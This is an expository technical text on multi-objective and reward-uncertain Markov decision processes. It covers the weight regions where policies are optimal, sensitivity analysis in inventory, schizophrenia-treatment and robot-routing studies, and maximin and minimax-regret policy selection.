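A designer can't tell from counts alone what the policies do. Barrett and Narayanan give a small example in which an agent collects two resources on a grid and brings them back to its home base. It can carry both at once. Each time it steps on one of the two squares with enemies, it has a 10% chance of being attacked. If attacked, it loses what it is carrying and starts again from home. The features are the attacks suffered and the amounts of each resource delivered, and γ is 0.9.

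For nonnegative weights, six policies are optimal somewhere:

- fetch resource 1 and avoid both enemies,
- fetch resource 1 and pass through the first enemy's square once,
- fetch resource 1 and pass through that square both ways,
- fetch resource 2 and avoid both enemies,
- fetch both resources, avoiding the first enemy but not the second,
- fetch both resources and pass through both enemies' squares.

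Since the three weights sum to 1, the regions can be drawn in a triangle. Moving around the triangle changes both what the agent collects and how much risk it takes. If the designer raises the weight on attacks and leaves the other weights alone, the expected number of attacks can't rise, so any switch among the three policies that fetch only resource 1 must go from two passes through the enemy's square toward none.

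The list does not include fetching both resources while avoiding both enemies. Like location 4 in the maze, this plan may be a sensible compromise, but for any nonnegative weights another policy does at least as well. A designer could therefore try every combination of such weights without getting this behavior.

### Narrow regions in a treasure hunt

Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé (2014), in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much of the weight range each policy occupies. In their Bountiful Sea Treasure problem, a submarine searches a 10-by-11 grid with ten treasures, and more distant treasures are worth more. The two objectives are to save time and to collect a large treasure. The researchers set the treasure values so that the shortest route to each treasure is optimal for some weights.

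In a sweep through the weights, one policy was optimal over a large part of the range, and the others were optimal only in much narrower intervals. A designer trying weights at random would therefore see the same behavior repeatedly.

Their method searches mainly near the boundaries between regions. It first solves the problem at both ends of the weight range. If the two policies differ, it solves the problem at the midpoint and repeats the procedure on each half whose ends have different policies. It can skip any interval whose ends have the same policy, because regions are convex and no other policy can be strictly better in between. With three objectives, the method divides squares instead of intervals, and each division requires solving the problem at up to five new points. With four objectives, it divides cubes, and each division requires up to 19 new points.

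This search found all ten policies in fewer than 100 solutions, while random weights had found only eight on average after 1,000. With 1,000 random draws, there is about a 20% chance of missing a region that covers 0.16% of the range. Since the random search missed two of the ten policies on average, at least one region must be about that narrow or narrower, assuming that the learning runs found the correct policies.

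Adding a third objective, a penalty for depth, makes the problem harder. There are still ten optimal policies, but one of them is optimal in 95% of the weight space. Trying every combination of weights in steps of 0.001, about half a million in total, found only seven of the ten. The search by repeated division found all ten, though it needed many more solutions than with two objectives.

In some problems, random sampling does find every optimal behavior. The same study tested a variant of the resource-gathering task with time, gold and gems as objectives. It has four optimal policies, each with a large region. The study's search found all four in five solutions, while random weights took more than 50 on average.

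Testing only extreme weights can also miss outcomes that are optimal at other weights. Yang gives an example with three possible outcomes, (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), and weights between −1 and 1. At all four combinations of extreme weights, one of the first two outcomes is best. But at weights (1, 0), the third outcome is best because it is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.

### A region's share depends on how the weights are drawn

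A region's size, such as 95% of weight space, depends on how that space is measured. For the guinea pig that is best off at location 3, several natural measures give different sizes.

| How the hay and carrot weights are drawn | Share of weights for which location 3 is best |
|---|---|
| Hay weight uniform from 0 to 1, carrot weight is the remainder | 20% |
| Both weights independently uniform from 0 to 1 | 33% |
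| Random direction, both weights positive | 25% |
| Random direction, negative weights allowed | 6% |

The sizes of the regions also depend on the units of the features. If the experimenter measures carrot in units one-tenth as large, all the carrot amounts become ten times as high. The food and the animals are the same, but the thresholds for the hay weight move from 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.87 and 0.94. Location 2, which has only carrot, is now best for 87% of the range instead of 40%, and location 3 for 7% instead of 20%.

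This may partly explain why one policy occupies so much of the weight range in Bountiful Sea Treasure, where treasure values are much larger numbers than trip lengths. A designer could spread the regions more evenly by rescaling the features, without changing the set of optimal policies, so a policy's large share doesn't mean it is a good compromise or that most people would prefer it.

A region's size does not always have a natural expression as a share of all possible weights. In Luo and Pappas's sensor problem, the penalty per transmission can be any positive number, so a percentage would require an arbitrary upper limit or a probability distribution. An engineer can instead compare the interval of penalties for which one waiting time is optimal with the uncertainty about the true value of the penalty.

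### What random test problems can't show

The counts from random problems are averages for one way of generating problems, and they don't predict the count for a particular system. With four reward variables, the mean was 6,116 regions and the standard deviation was 5,514, so problems with the same numbers of states and reward variables can differ by thousands of regions.

Real problems also have structure that random ones lack. In the test problems, an action leads to states chosen at random, so an agent can often get from one part of the problem to another in a few steps. In a building or on a road network, an agent may have to pass through many places in order, and an early choice can restrict what it can do much later. Such structure might produce more regions or fewer. The random problems also provide little evidence about the carefully constructed worst cases.

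Random problems also do not test how an algorithm handles exact alignments of policies, which almost never occur in random problems but can be common in regular grids. An algorithm that works on thousands of random problems may still miscount the regions of a simple grid.

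## Sensitivity analysis in medicine, operations and robot routing

Counts from random problems are a poor guide to any particular system, but several researchers have calculated regions for real problems. The weights in these problems are business costs, patients' priorities or the importance of traffic rules.

### Two uncertain costs in a shop

*Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) considers a shop that restocks a single item. In each period, customers want zero, one or two items, with equal probability. The shop sells an item for $150, buys it for $20 and pays $5 per period to store it. It can hold three items, and it must place an order whenever it has none. If demand exceeds the stock, one customer waits for the next delivery. The manager estimates that placing an order of any size costs $40 and that leaving a customer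 waiting costs $100, but is unsure of both figures. The discount factor is 0.9.

With these estimates, the best policy is to bring the stock up to three items whenever it falls below two. To find how wrong the estimates can be before another policy becomes better, Tan and Hartman use the Bellman inequalities, with one inequality for each alternative action in each state:

c + b₁ρ₁ + b₂ρ₂ ≥ 0.

Here c is the lead of the policy's action over the alternative at the estimated costs, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the relative errors in the two estimates (0.1 means the true cost is 10% higher than estimated). The numbers b₁ and b₂ give the effect of each error on the lead. Solving the problem once gives c, b₁ and b₂, so the manager doesn't need to solve it again for other costs.

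The tightest inequality applies when the shop has one item left. Ordering two more brings in $50 in this period and a discounted $808.50 later, for a total of $858.50. Ordering nothing brings in $130 now and $727.65 later, or $857.65. The policy's lead is therefore only $0.85. In dollars, it equals

0.85 − 0.49 × (ordering cost − 40) + 0.30 × (waiting cost − 100).

Adding a dollar to the ordering cost reduces the lead by only 49 cents, because a shop that doesn't order now will probably have to order soon anyway. Adding a dollar to the waiting cost increases the lead by 30 cents, because a shop that doesn't order has a one-in-three chance of leaving a customer waiting in the next period, and costs in that period are multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9.

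If only the ordering cost is wrong, the policy stays optimal between $21.67 and $41.73, or from 46% below the estimate to about 4% above it. Below $21.67, the shop should order one item fewer each time. If only the waiting cost is wrong, the policy stays optimal at any cost above $97.17, which is 3% below the estimate.

As with Louis's two weights in the maze, these separate ranges don't guarantee anything when both costs are wrong.

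| Ordering cost | Waiting cost | Lead of ordering two items over ordering none |
|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | $100 | $0.85 |
| $41.20 | $100 | $0.26 |
| $40.00 | $98 | $0.25 |
| $41.20 | $98 | −$0.34 |
| $44.00 | $110 | $1.89 |

An ordering cost of $41.20 and a waiting cost of $98 are both within their separate ranges, but each reduces the $0.85 lead by more than half, so together they change the optimal policy. In the last row, an ordering cost of $44 is outside its range, but the policy stays optimal because a higher waiting cost more than makes up for it.

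For errors in both costs, Tan and Hartman calculate a tolerance, the largest percentage by which both estimates can be wrong in any direction without changing the policy. This is the margin, but with the size of a change measured by its largest percentage instead of its length. The lead shrinks fastest when the ordering cost rises and the waiting cost falls, so the tolerance is 0.85/(19.6 + 30), or 1.7%. Tan and Hartman round this to 2%, which is slightly too high, since 2% errors in those directions give a lead of −$0.14.

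The tolerance falls to about 0.9% if the costs can also vary from period to period. Ordering now costs $40 and saves an expected $20.40 in later ordering costs. If every order costs 1% more than estimated, an extra 20 cents saved later partly offsets the extra 40 cents spent now. But if orders cost 1% more now and 1% less later, both errors favor waiting, and ordering's lead over waiting shrinks by 60 cents. Tan and Hartman prove that allowing costs to vary over time can never raise the tolerance. An analyst who assumes constant costs may therefore overestimate a policy's tolerance.

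### Treatments for schizophrenia

Unlike a shop's costs, the amount of weight gain a patient should accept for milder symptoms can't be settled by better measurement. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy therefore developed a method that calculates, for each patient state, the weights at which each treatment is best. They tested it on simulated data in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (2010) and applied it to a real trial in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012).

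The trial was CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), an 18-month study of 1,460 people with schizophrenia. In its first phase, most patients received one of five drugs at random: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. At each monthly visit, they could switch to a second drug. If the first drug had not controlled their symptoms, they had a 50% chance of receiving clozapine, and otherwise received olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine. If the side effects had been unacceptable, they received olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine or ziprasidone at random.

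The analysis uses three features measured when a patient left the study: symptom severity, body mass index and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues convert each to a percentile relative to patients at the start of the trial, and reverse the first two so that a higher number is always better. The three weights sum to 1.

The calculation begins with the second drug. A linear regression predicts each outcome from the drug, the patient's symptoms at the start of the phase and background facts such as a recent hospital stay. The prediction for a weighted sum of outcomes is the weighted sum of the separate predictions, so the researchers need only one regression per outcome. With two outcomes, each drug's predicted value for a given patient is a straight line when plotted against the weight, as the value of each location was in the guinea pig maze.

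The first drug is harder to evaluate, because its value depends on which drug comes next, and the best second drug depends on the weights. The method assumes that the patient keeps the same weights and later takes the best second drug for those weights. It splits the weight range wherever the best second drug changes for any patient in the data, and runs the regression at each of these points. In the 2010 tests, which simulated 1,290 patients with three treatment stages and three treatments at each, the estimated value of a first treatment typically changed slope at about 3,160 points in the weight range. The calculation took about six seconds. The CATIE value functions also have many pieces, but the recommended drug is mostly the same in adjacent pieces.

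A regression prediction is a weighted sum of other patients' results, and some results can have negative coefficients. The estimated value of a first drug may therefore not be convex in the reward weights, although the true value is. Barrett and Narayanan's method relies on convexity, so it cannot be applied directly.

The next table shows the results for symptoms and body weight alone. "Never best" means that the drug is not the best choice at any symptom level, whatever the reward weights.

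| Patients | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only body weight counts | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the trial | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| First drug did not work | Clozapine | One of the other three (analyzed as a group) | None |
| First drug had unacceptable side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are mild | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

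Clozapine is the best drug for patients whose first drug did not work, unless they care strongly about their weight. The researchers grouped the alternatives because this part of the trial had relatively few patients. For patients who had unacceptable side effects and at least moderate symptoms, the best drug changes from olanzapine to risperidone and then to ziprasidone as body weight becomes more important.

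The 2010 paper gives a way to show that a drug is never best for the last decision in a trial without checking every combination of symptom level and weight. If a drug is best anywhere, it is also best either on the edge of the range of combinations or at a point where three drugs tie. Four drugs form only four groups of three, so there are few ties to check.

When Lizotte and colleagues added quality of life as a third outcome, they drew the regions for patients with median symptoms as areas of a triangle. Among patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, the best choice usually depended on the weight given to body mass index and very little on how the rest was split between symptoms and quality of life. The researchers suggest that this is because better symptom control also improves quality of life. For patients starting the trial with median symptoms, only olanzapine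 and ziprasidone were ever best, but across all symptom levels, each of the five first drugs was best for some weights. Two of them had never been best when only symptoms and body weight counted, so whether a drug is ever best depends on which outcomes the analyst includes.

Each boundary can be presented to a patient as an exchange rate. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, a conference poster by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, recommends a certain treatment to patients who would give up at most 7 points of symptom reduction for 1 point of better functioning. This is equivalent to a weight of at most 7/8 on functioning, but most people would find the exchange rate easier to judge.

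As in the maze, the thresholds depend on the units. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the body-weight score by 50 in one CATIE analysis, the same three drugs were best in the same order, but two of the regions shrank to narrow ranges near zero.

### Estimated outcomes make the boundaries uncertain

The boundaries in the maze are known exactly because the amounts of food are. In a trial, researchers estimate the feature expectations from a limited number of patients, and any error in those estimates moves the boundaries.

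Suppose drug A leads drug B by 10 percentile points on symptoms and trails by 20 on body weight. Drug A is then better when the weight on body weight is below 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33. If its true lead on symptoms is 5 points, the boundary is at 0.20, and if it is 15 points, the boundary is at 0.43. Either drug could be better for a patient who puts a weight of 0.3 on body weight, even if the patient's preferences are known perfectly. Errors of this size can also create or remove a narrow region of weights where a drug is best, so a drug that appears never to be best may be only slightly behind.

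Lizotte and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not measure this uncertainty or correct for bias from missing data. Standard confidence intervals for a regression are not enough, because the value of the first drug depends on an estimated choice of the second. Special methods developed for a single reward require repeated resampling of the data, which would be slow to combine with a calculation over all weights. The drug regions are therefore best read as estimates for further study rather than precise thresholds for prescribing.

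### Preferences that are not a weighted sum

In *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, Lizotte and Laber (2016) question two other assumptions: that a patient's preferences are a weighted sum, and that they stay the same throughout treatment. For example, a patient who has experienced a drug's side effects may care more about avoiding them next time.

Lizotte and Laber also object that a weighted sum eliminates moderate options too readily. In their example, four treatments score (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6) on two outcomes. The two moderate treatments are never best, like location 4 in the maze. They argue that a doctor should still see the third treatment, because some patients would prefer a balanced result. The fourth is worse than the third on both outcomes, but only by 0.3. If that difference is clinically unimportant, the doctor may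 have a good reason to prefer the fourth, such as its price or an allergy.

Lizotte and Laber reanalyzed CATIE with several rules for deciding which first drugs to show. A drug passes the Pareto rule if at least one combination of that drug and a plan for the second drug is Pareto optimal. Their "practical" rule also ignores differences of up to 2.5 percentile points and removes drugs that offer a negligible gain on one outcome but a substantial loss on the other. The cautious version keeps a drug only if it passes under every plan considered for the second drug.

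| Rule | Mean number of drugs shown, out of five | Patient states with at least one drug removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed weights | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto | 4.14 | 68% |
| Practical | 4.30 | 55% |
| Practical, cautious version | 2.56 | 100% |

The calculation has to cover possible plans for the second drug. For patients who had stopped the first drug because of side effects, there were more than 10^124 ways to assign each patient one of the recommended drugs. Lizotte and Laber kept only the 1,213 plans that their linear model could express.

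They argue that, of two acceptable rules, the one that leaves more choice is better. But a list of four of the five drugs gives a doctor little help in choosing. The weighted-sum analysis narrows the options much further and may be more useful to a patient who can state an exchange rate, provided that a weighted sum describes what the patient wants.

Other researchers rank the outcomes instead of weighting them. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) defines an optimal treatment strategy for outcomes ranked by priority and shows that this strategy maximizes average utility for a large class of utility functions. The paper applies the method to a trial on preventing HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

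### Traffic rules for an industrial robot

*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) describes a factory robot that plans routes under rules set by an operator. The operator draws one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map of the building. The robot may break a rule if that saves enough time. A route's cost is its travel time plus, for each rule, a weight times the number of map segments on which the route breaks it. The operator does not choose these weights, which are in units of time, so the software has to learn them from the operator's choices between routes.

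Suppose the route that obeys every rule takes 100 seconds, and a shortcut takes 80 seconds but crosses four segments of an area the robot is supposed to avoid. The robot should take the longer route if the rule's weight is above 5 seconds per segment. Weights of 6 and 600 both lead to the longer route, so we can't determine which one the robot uses from its choice between these two routes.

Wilde and colleagues use the term "equivalence region" for a set of weights that share the same best route. They used the layout of a real industrial facility, represented as a graph with 5,185 vertices, and three sets of constraints drawn by people they recruited. The sets contained 26, 41 and 52 constraints and covered 33%, 40% and 73% of the free space.

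The researchers do not report how many regions these problems have, and they prove that no efficient method can count the regions in general unless P = NP. If every segment has its own rule, giving a route's segments a weight of zero and all others a very large weight makes that route the best one. Counting the regions is then the same as counting all the routes between two points, which is known to be intractable. The researchers instead sampled weights and listed the distinct best routes. Sampling can miss narrow regions, as in the treasure hunt.

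The software shows the operator two routes at a time, one of which is the current favorite. After each answer, it updates the probability that the true weights lie in each listed region. An earlier method by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues chooses questions that rule out as much of the weight space as possible. Wilde and colleagues instead choose questions that rule out as many probable regions as possible. They do this because the regions differ enormously in volume, so a question can eliminate a large volume of weights that all lead to the same route while ruling out almost none of the other regions.

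They compared the two methods in 180 trials of 30 questions each, with simulated operators who sometimes gave the wrong answer. The region-based method identified the correct route in 70% of trials and the volume-based one in 40%. When 20% of the answers were wrong, the rates were 42% and 20%. Misjudging the operator's error rate by 10 percentage points had very little effect. In another simulation, on a map of a university campus with 50 random constraints, half the trials reached at least 90% confidence in the correct route within 50 questions.

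These results support dividing the weights by behavior before trying to learn them. But the researchers chose the true weights, and the simulated operators judged routes by a weighted sum. If a real person's preferences depended on the day of the week, for example, their choices would look erratic when modeled this way.

### Curved boundaries for transition probabilities

In all these examples, the uncertain numbers are part of the reward, so the boundaries are flat for any one patient or task. The boundaries can curve when the uncertain numbers are transition probabilities, because calculating a policy's value involves adding rewards across steps but multiplying the probabilities of successive moves.

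If the door in the earlier stay-or-go problem sticks and opens with probability p, then with γ = 0.9 and w_b = 1, staying is optimal when w_a ≥ 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p). The boundary between staying and going is therefore curved in p. The agent should stay at p = 0.4 and w_a = 0.79, and also at p = 1 and w_a = 0.91. Halfway between these points, at p = 0.7 and w_a = 0.85, it should go, because going is worth 8.63 and staying 8.50. If only the reward weights varied, staying would also be optimal at the midpoint, because the set of weights for which a policy is optimal is convex.

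Chan and Maaz (2024), in *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry*, study this difficulty in health economics, where analysts model patients moving between states of health and compare the costs and benefits of treatments. In one of their examples, a patient is healthy, sick or dead. A healthy period is worth 1 and a sick one 0.5, and the question is whether the expected total is at least 3. They fix the chance of falling ill at 0.4 and the chance of recovering at 0.1, and vary the chances of staying healthy and staying sick. (The remaining probability is the chance of dying.)

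| Chance of staying healthy | Chance of staying sick | Expected total for a healthy patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 3.18 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | 2.14 |

The first two rows meet the target, but the third, halfway between them, falls well short. Testing a grid of values therefore doesn't show that every value between two successes also succeeds.

Chan and Maaz write such questions as polynomial inequalities and use cylindrical algebraic decomposition to divide the parameter space into cells in which no polynomial changes sign. Testing one point in a cell therefore shows whether the inequalities hold throughout it. For general polynomials, the number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of parameters. Chan and Maaz show that it grows only singly exponentially for their class of problems, although even deciding whether a solution exists remains NP-hard for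 that class.

They apply the method to a plan to deliver defibrillators by drone to people in cardiac arrest in Ontario. The original study had varied the uncertain parameters one at a time, which is common practice. According to a review that Chan and Maaz cite, 86% of cost-effectiveness studies did this, while only 45% varied several parameters together. For a network of 20 drones, Chan and Maaz find that the plan is cost-effective when

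m ≤ 154.46u − 132.46uq,

where m is the true cost of the drones as a multiple of the estimate, u is the probability that a bystander uses the defibrillator, and q is the first-year death rate among survivors in the best neurological condition. The product uq makes the boundary curve, because the effect of the death rate depends on how often people use the device.

With the original values of u = 0.457 and q = 0.013, the drones could cost almost 70 times the estimate and still be worthwhile. The original study tested only 2 and 5 times the estimate. Even if bystanders used 5% of the defibrillators, the limit would be about 7.6 times the estimate. These figures assume the rest of the model is right, and they compare one drone network with no drones, not with every possible policy. Finding where the best policy changes would require a surface like this for each competing policy.

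### What the users could not tell from their weights

The ranges show that an ordering cost of $42 would change the best policy, which a manager couldn't tell from the shop's estimates of $40 and $100 alone. The manager also needs to know how the shop's behavior would change. Under the original policy, a shop that starts with no one waiting never keeps a customer waiting. If the ordering cost is slightly above $41.73, the best policy is to reorder only when the shelf is empty, and a customer then waits in one period out of nine. The shop's value is almost the same under both policies, but a manager who worries about the shop's reputation may still care which one it uses.

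Lizotte and colleagues conclude that for a patient near a boundary, the two drugs are nearly tied, so the doctor and patient can choose on other grounds, such as cost or how often to take a dose.

Only the robot research tested whether such information changes what people ask for. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), participants drew traffic rules for a robot that moved materials around an industrial facility. The software first planned routes that obeyed all the rules, then offered faster routes that broke some of them. Nearly all participants accepted at least some of these. Within 20 choices, the robot's performance improved by 14% on average, with the largest improvements for people whose original rules had slowed the robot most.

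## Planning for a whole set of possible weights

A shop manager may know only that placing an order costs between $30 and $50, and a robot's operator may be unable to put any number on the importance of a rule. In such cases, a designer can look for a policy that does acceptably well under all the possible weights instead of trying to find the exact ones. Researchers mainly use two definitions of "acceptably well", which can lead to different behavior.

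### Lowest value and largest regret

Let W be the set of weight vectors the designer considers possible, usually a convex polytope such as a range for each weight. The maximin policy is the one with the highest guaranteed value:

maximin value = max over π of min over w in W of w·μ(π).

The second definition uses the regret of π under w, which is V*(w) − w·μ(π), the value lost by not following the best policy for w. The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over W, and the minimax regret policy makes this as small as possible:

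minimax regret = min over π of max over w in W of [V*(w) − w·μ(π)].

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the weights under which that policy falls furthest short of the best alternative.

In the guinea pig maze, suppose the experimenter knows only that an animal's hay weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

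| Location | Value at h = 0.3 | Value at h = 0.7 | Lowest value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | **0.10** |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

A location's lowest value and largest regret each occur at an end of the range, so we only need to check the two ends. The location's value is linear in h, and the best value is convex in h, so the regret is convex too. With more weights, the same argument applies to the corners of W.

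Location 3 is the best choice by both definitions, and no gamble among the locations has a lower maximum regret. For any gamble, the regrets at the two ends add up to 1.4 minus the total food it yields. No location yields more than 1.2 in total, so the two regrets add up to at least 0.2, and one of them is at least 0.1.

The definitions disagree about an animal that likes hay at least as much as carrot, so that h is between 0.5 and 1. Location 3 is worth 0.6 to every such animal, while location 1 is worth only 0.5 to Louis, who likes both foods equally. Maximin therefore chooses location 3. But Chester, who likes only hay, would lose 0.4 at location 3, while Louis would lose only 0.1 at location 1. By maximum regret, location 1 is the best single location. (A gamble that picks location 1 with probability 0.8 and location 3 otherwise reduces the maximum regret to 0.08.)

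### What the regret says about behavior

If the minimax regret is zero, one policy is optimal for every weight vector in W, and learning more about the weights can't lead to a better policy. This happens in the maze when the hay weight is known to be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the minimax regret is positive, no single policy is optimal for all of W, so at least one boundary runs through W.

A positive minimax regret also limits how much the designer could gain by learning the exact weights. Regan and Boutilier point out that no policy can beat the minimax regret policy by more than this amount, whatever the true weights are. If the hay weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, a feeding trial that revealed its exact value would gain the designer at most 0.1 per run.

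However, the possible behaviors can be quite different even when the minimax regret is small. If the hay weight is between 0.59 and 0.61, the minimax regret is only 0.005, but the best diet changes from some carrot to none within that range.

Low regret in one environment may not carry over to another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to learn how each stakeholder weighs the outcomes of a transplant policy and to reuse the answers when the available policies change. The paper notes that a regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't transfer to another, and that a small bound doesn't show that anyone's weights were learned accurately. In the maze, the range of hay weights from 0.4 to 0.6 allows zero regret only while location 3 is available. Without location 3, the best single location is location 4, with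 a maximum regret of 0.08.

### A good compromise that no weights would select

A different maze has three stashes, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.45, 0.45], and the hay weight could be anything from 0 to 1. The third stash is worth 0.45 to every animal, and one of the other two is always worth at least 0.5, so the third is never optimal. But it is the best single choice by maximum regret. Choosing the hay stash gives a regret of 1 if the animal likes only carrot, and choosing the carrot stash gives a regret of 1 if it likes only hay. The third stash's regret is never above 0.55, but a designer who considered only supported policies would miss it.

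A coin toss between the first two stashes does better still. On average it is worth 0.5 to every animal, so its maximum regret is 0.5. No gamble has a lower maximum regret, because the regrets at h = 0 and h = 1 always add up to at least 1.

The coin toss is better than the third stash for every animal, and a similar result holds in general. If a policy is not optimal for any weights in a convex set W, some policy beats it at each weight vector, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single mixture of policies beats it at all of them. According to Regan and Boutilier, *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) shows that some mixture of supported policies always achieves the minimax regret. The list of supported policies is therefore enough, but only for a designer who can randomize.

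The coin's guarantee holds only on average. On any one run, Chester loses either nothing or 1, while at the third stash he would lose 0.55 every time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also notes that randomization can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the states are patients' health conditions and the actions are treatments.

A designer can sometimes prepare several deterministic policies and choose among them once the uncertainty is resolved. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rescue team that trains for a few plans and picks one after inspecting the disaster area. In the paper's benchmarks, moving from one policy to two reduced the maximum regret the most, and in two of them it fell to zero.

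The maze shows that this needn't happen. With a hay weight between 0.3 and 0.7, location 3 alone has a maximum regret of 0.1. The best pair, locations 2 and 4, has a maximum regret of 0.09, so a second policy hardly helps. This pair includes location 4 even though that location isn't optimal for any weights. With three policies, locations 1, 2 and 3 reduce the maximum regret to zero.

### Why the exact calculation is hard

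A fixed policy's lowest value over W is easy to find because the value is linear in the weights. Its largest regret is harder to find because regret is convex in the weights, so the maximum could be at any corner of W. Regan and Boutilier's random problems had ten states and five actions, with a separate range for each of the 50 rewards, so W had more than 10^15 corners. Xu and Mannor prove that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

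When few weights are uncertain, the calculation is not hard. A designer can solve an ordinary decision problem at each corner to find the best value there, then use one linear program to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all the corners.

This shortcut relies on randomization, because a linear program can return a policy that mixes actions. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy for a finite list of environments is NP-hard. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause becomes an environment in which the agent visits the variables in order, picks a value for each, and earns a reward if one of its choices satisfies the clause. A deterministic policy therefore assigns a value to every variable, and it has zero regret in all the environments only if that assignment satisfies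 every clause. In this proof the environments differ in their transitions, not their reward weights.

When W has too many corners to check, the designer can use the list of supported policies instead. The adversary compares the designer's policy with one that is optimal for some weights in W, so this rival must be on the list. For each rival, a small linear program finds the weights in W under which its value exceeds that of the designer's policy by the most. Xu and Mannor combine all these comparisons in one large linear program. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, this took more than 100 seconds for problems with over 1,000 supported policies.

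Regan and Boutilier instead use constraint generation, which adds the comparisons only as they become necessary:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals and weights listed so far.
2. Search the supported policies for the rival and weights that give this policy its largest regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the one from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the rival and weights to the list and repeat.

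In the original maze with h between 0.3 and 0.7, suppose the list starts with location 1 at h = 0.7. The first step chooses location 1, which has no regret at that weight. The second step finds that location 2 beats it by 0.4 at h = 0.3 and adds this comparison to the list. With both comparisons on the list, the first step now chooses location 3, with a regret of 0.1. No rival gives it a larger regret, so the search stops. On small random problems, this method took about a tenth as long as an earlier one that didn't use the supported policies.

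An incomplete list is often good enough. Let ε be the largest gap, over all weights in W, between the optimal value and the value of the best policy on the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that the minimax regret calculated from the list is too low by at most ε, and that the recommended policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible. In their random problems with 256 states, 500 supported policies brought the relative error below 2%. Finding those policies took under two hours, but each regret calculation then took less than half a second.

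Oh and Kim used random lines to find about 840 of roughly 10,700 policies, and these brought the error below 1%. On the same problems, a version of Regan and Boutilier's algorithm that explores promising policies first reached an error of 5% with only 72 policies, compared with 730 from the random lines, but it took about nine times as long. It did not reach 1% within its 20-minute limit.

A few policies are enough because leaving out one that is optimal only in a narrow region of weights usually changes the regret very little. But someone who wants to know every behavior that the possible weights could produce still needs the full list of policies.

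### Finding an optimal policy without finding the weights

Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret to decide what to ask a user whose reward is uncertain. They ask whether one reward number is above the middle of its current range, so either answer halves the range. Their method picks a number whose range is wide and whose state and action come up often under the recommended policy or the adversary's rival policy, so a number that matters to neither policy can stay uncertain.

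In the problems with 50 reward numbers, this method found a policy and proved it optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. A simpler method that always asked about the widest range narrowed the ranges to 16% of their original width but reduced the regret more slowly. Most of what the simpler method learned about the reward had no effect on the choice of policy.

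In a larger test, the task was to allocate computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. When the researchers used the maximin policy to choose the questions, the questions covered 68%.

As the user answers questions, the set of possible weights shrinks, and some supported policies on the list are no longer optimal for any remaining weights. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier replace these policies with others that make the list more accurate over the smaller set. To find the new policies, they look for the weights where the best policy on the list falls furthest short of the optimal value. In their tests, 500 policies reduced this shortfall to less than 1% of its initial value.

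### Trading the best estimate against the worst case

Both maximin and minimax regret treat every weight vector in W alike, although a designer often has a best estimate. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore maximize

λ × (value at the best estimate) + (1 − λ) × (lowest value over W),

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the designer relies on the estimate alone, and at λ = 0 this is maximin. They compute the best policies for all values of λ in one pass, using a linear program with one varying parameter. Like a reward weight, λ has ranges over which the same policy stays best. The designer can look at the whole curve before choosing a compromise.

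One example is a machine that costs more to run as it ages. The manager can replace it at a known cost or keep running it at an uncertain one. The policy that is best at the estimated costs has an expected total cost of 16.79, which rises to 29.28 in the worst case. The most cautious policy has an expected total cost of 18.76 at the estimated costs and 25.68 in the worst case, so it raises the first figure by 12% and lowers the second by 12%. Policies in between give less protection against the worst case but add less to the cost at the estimate.

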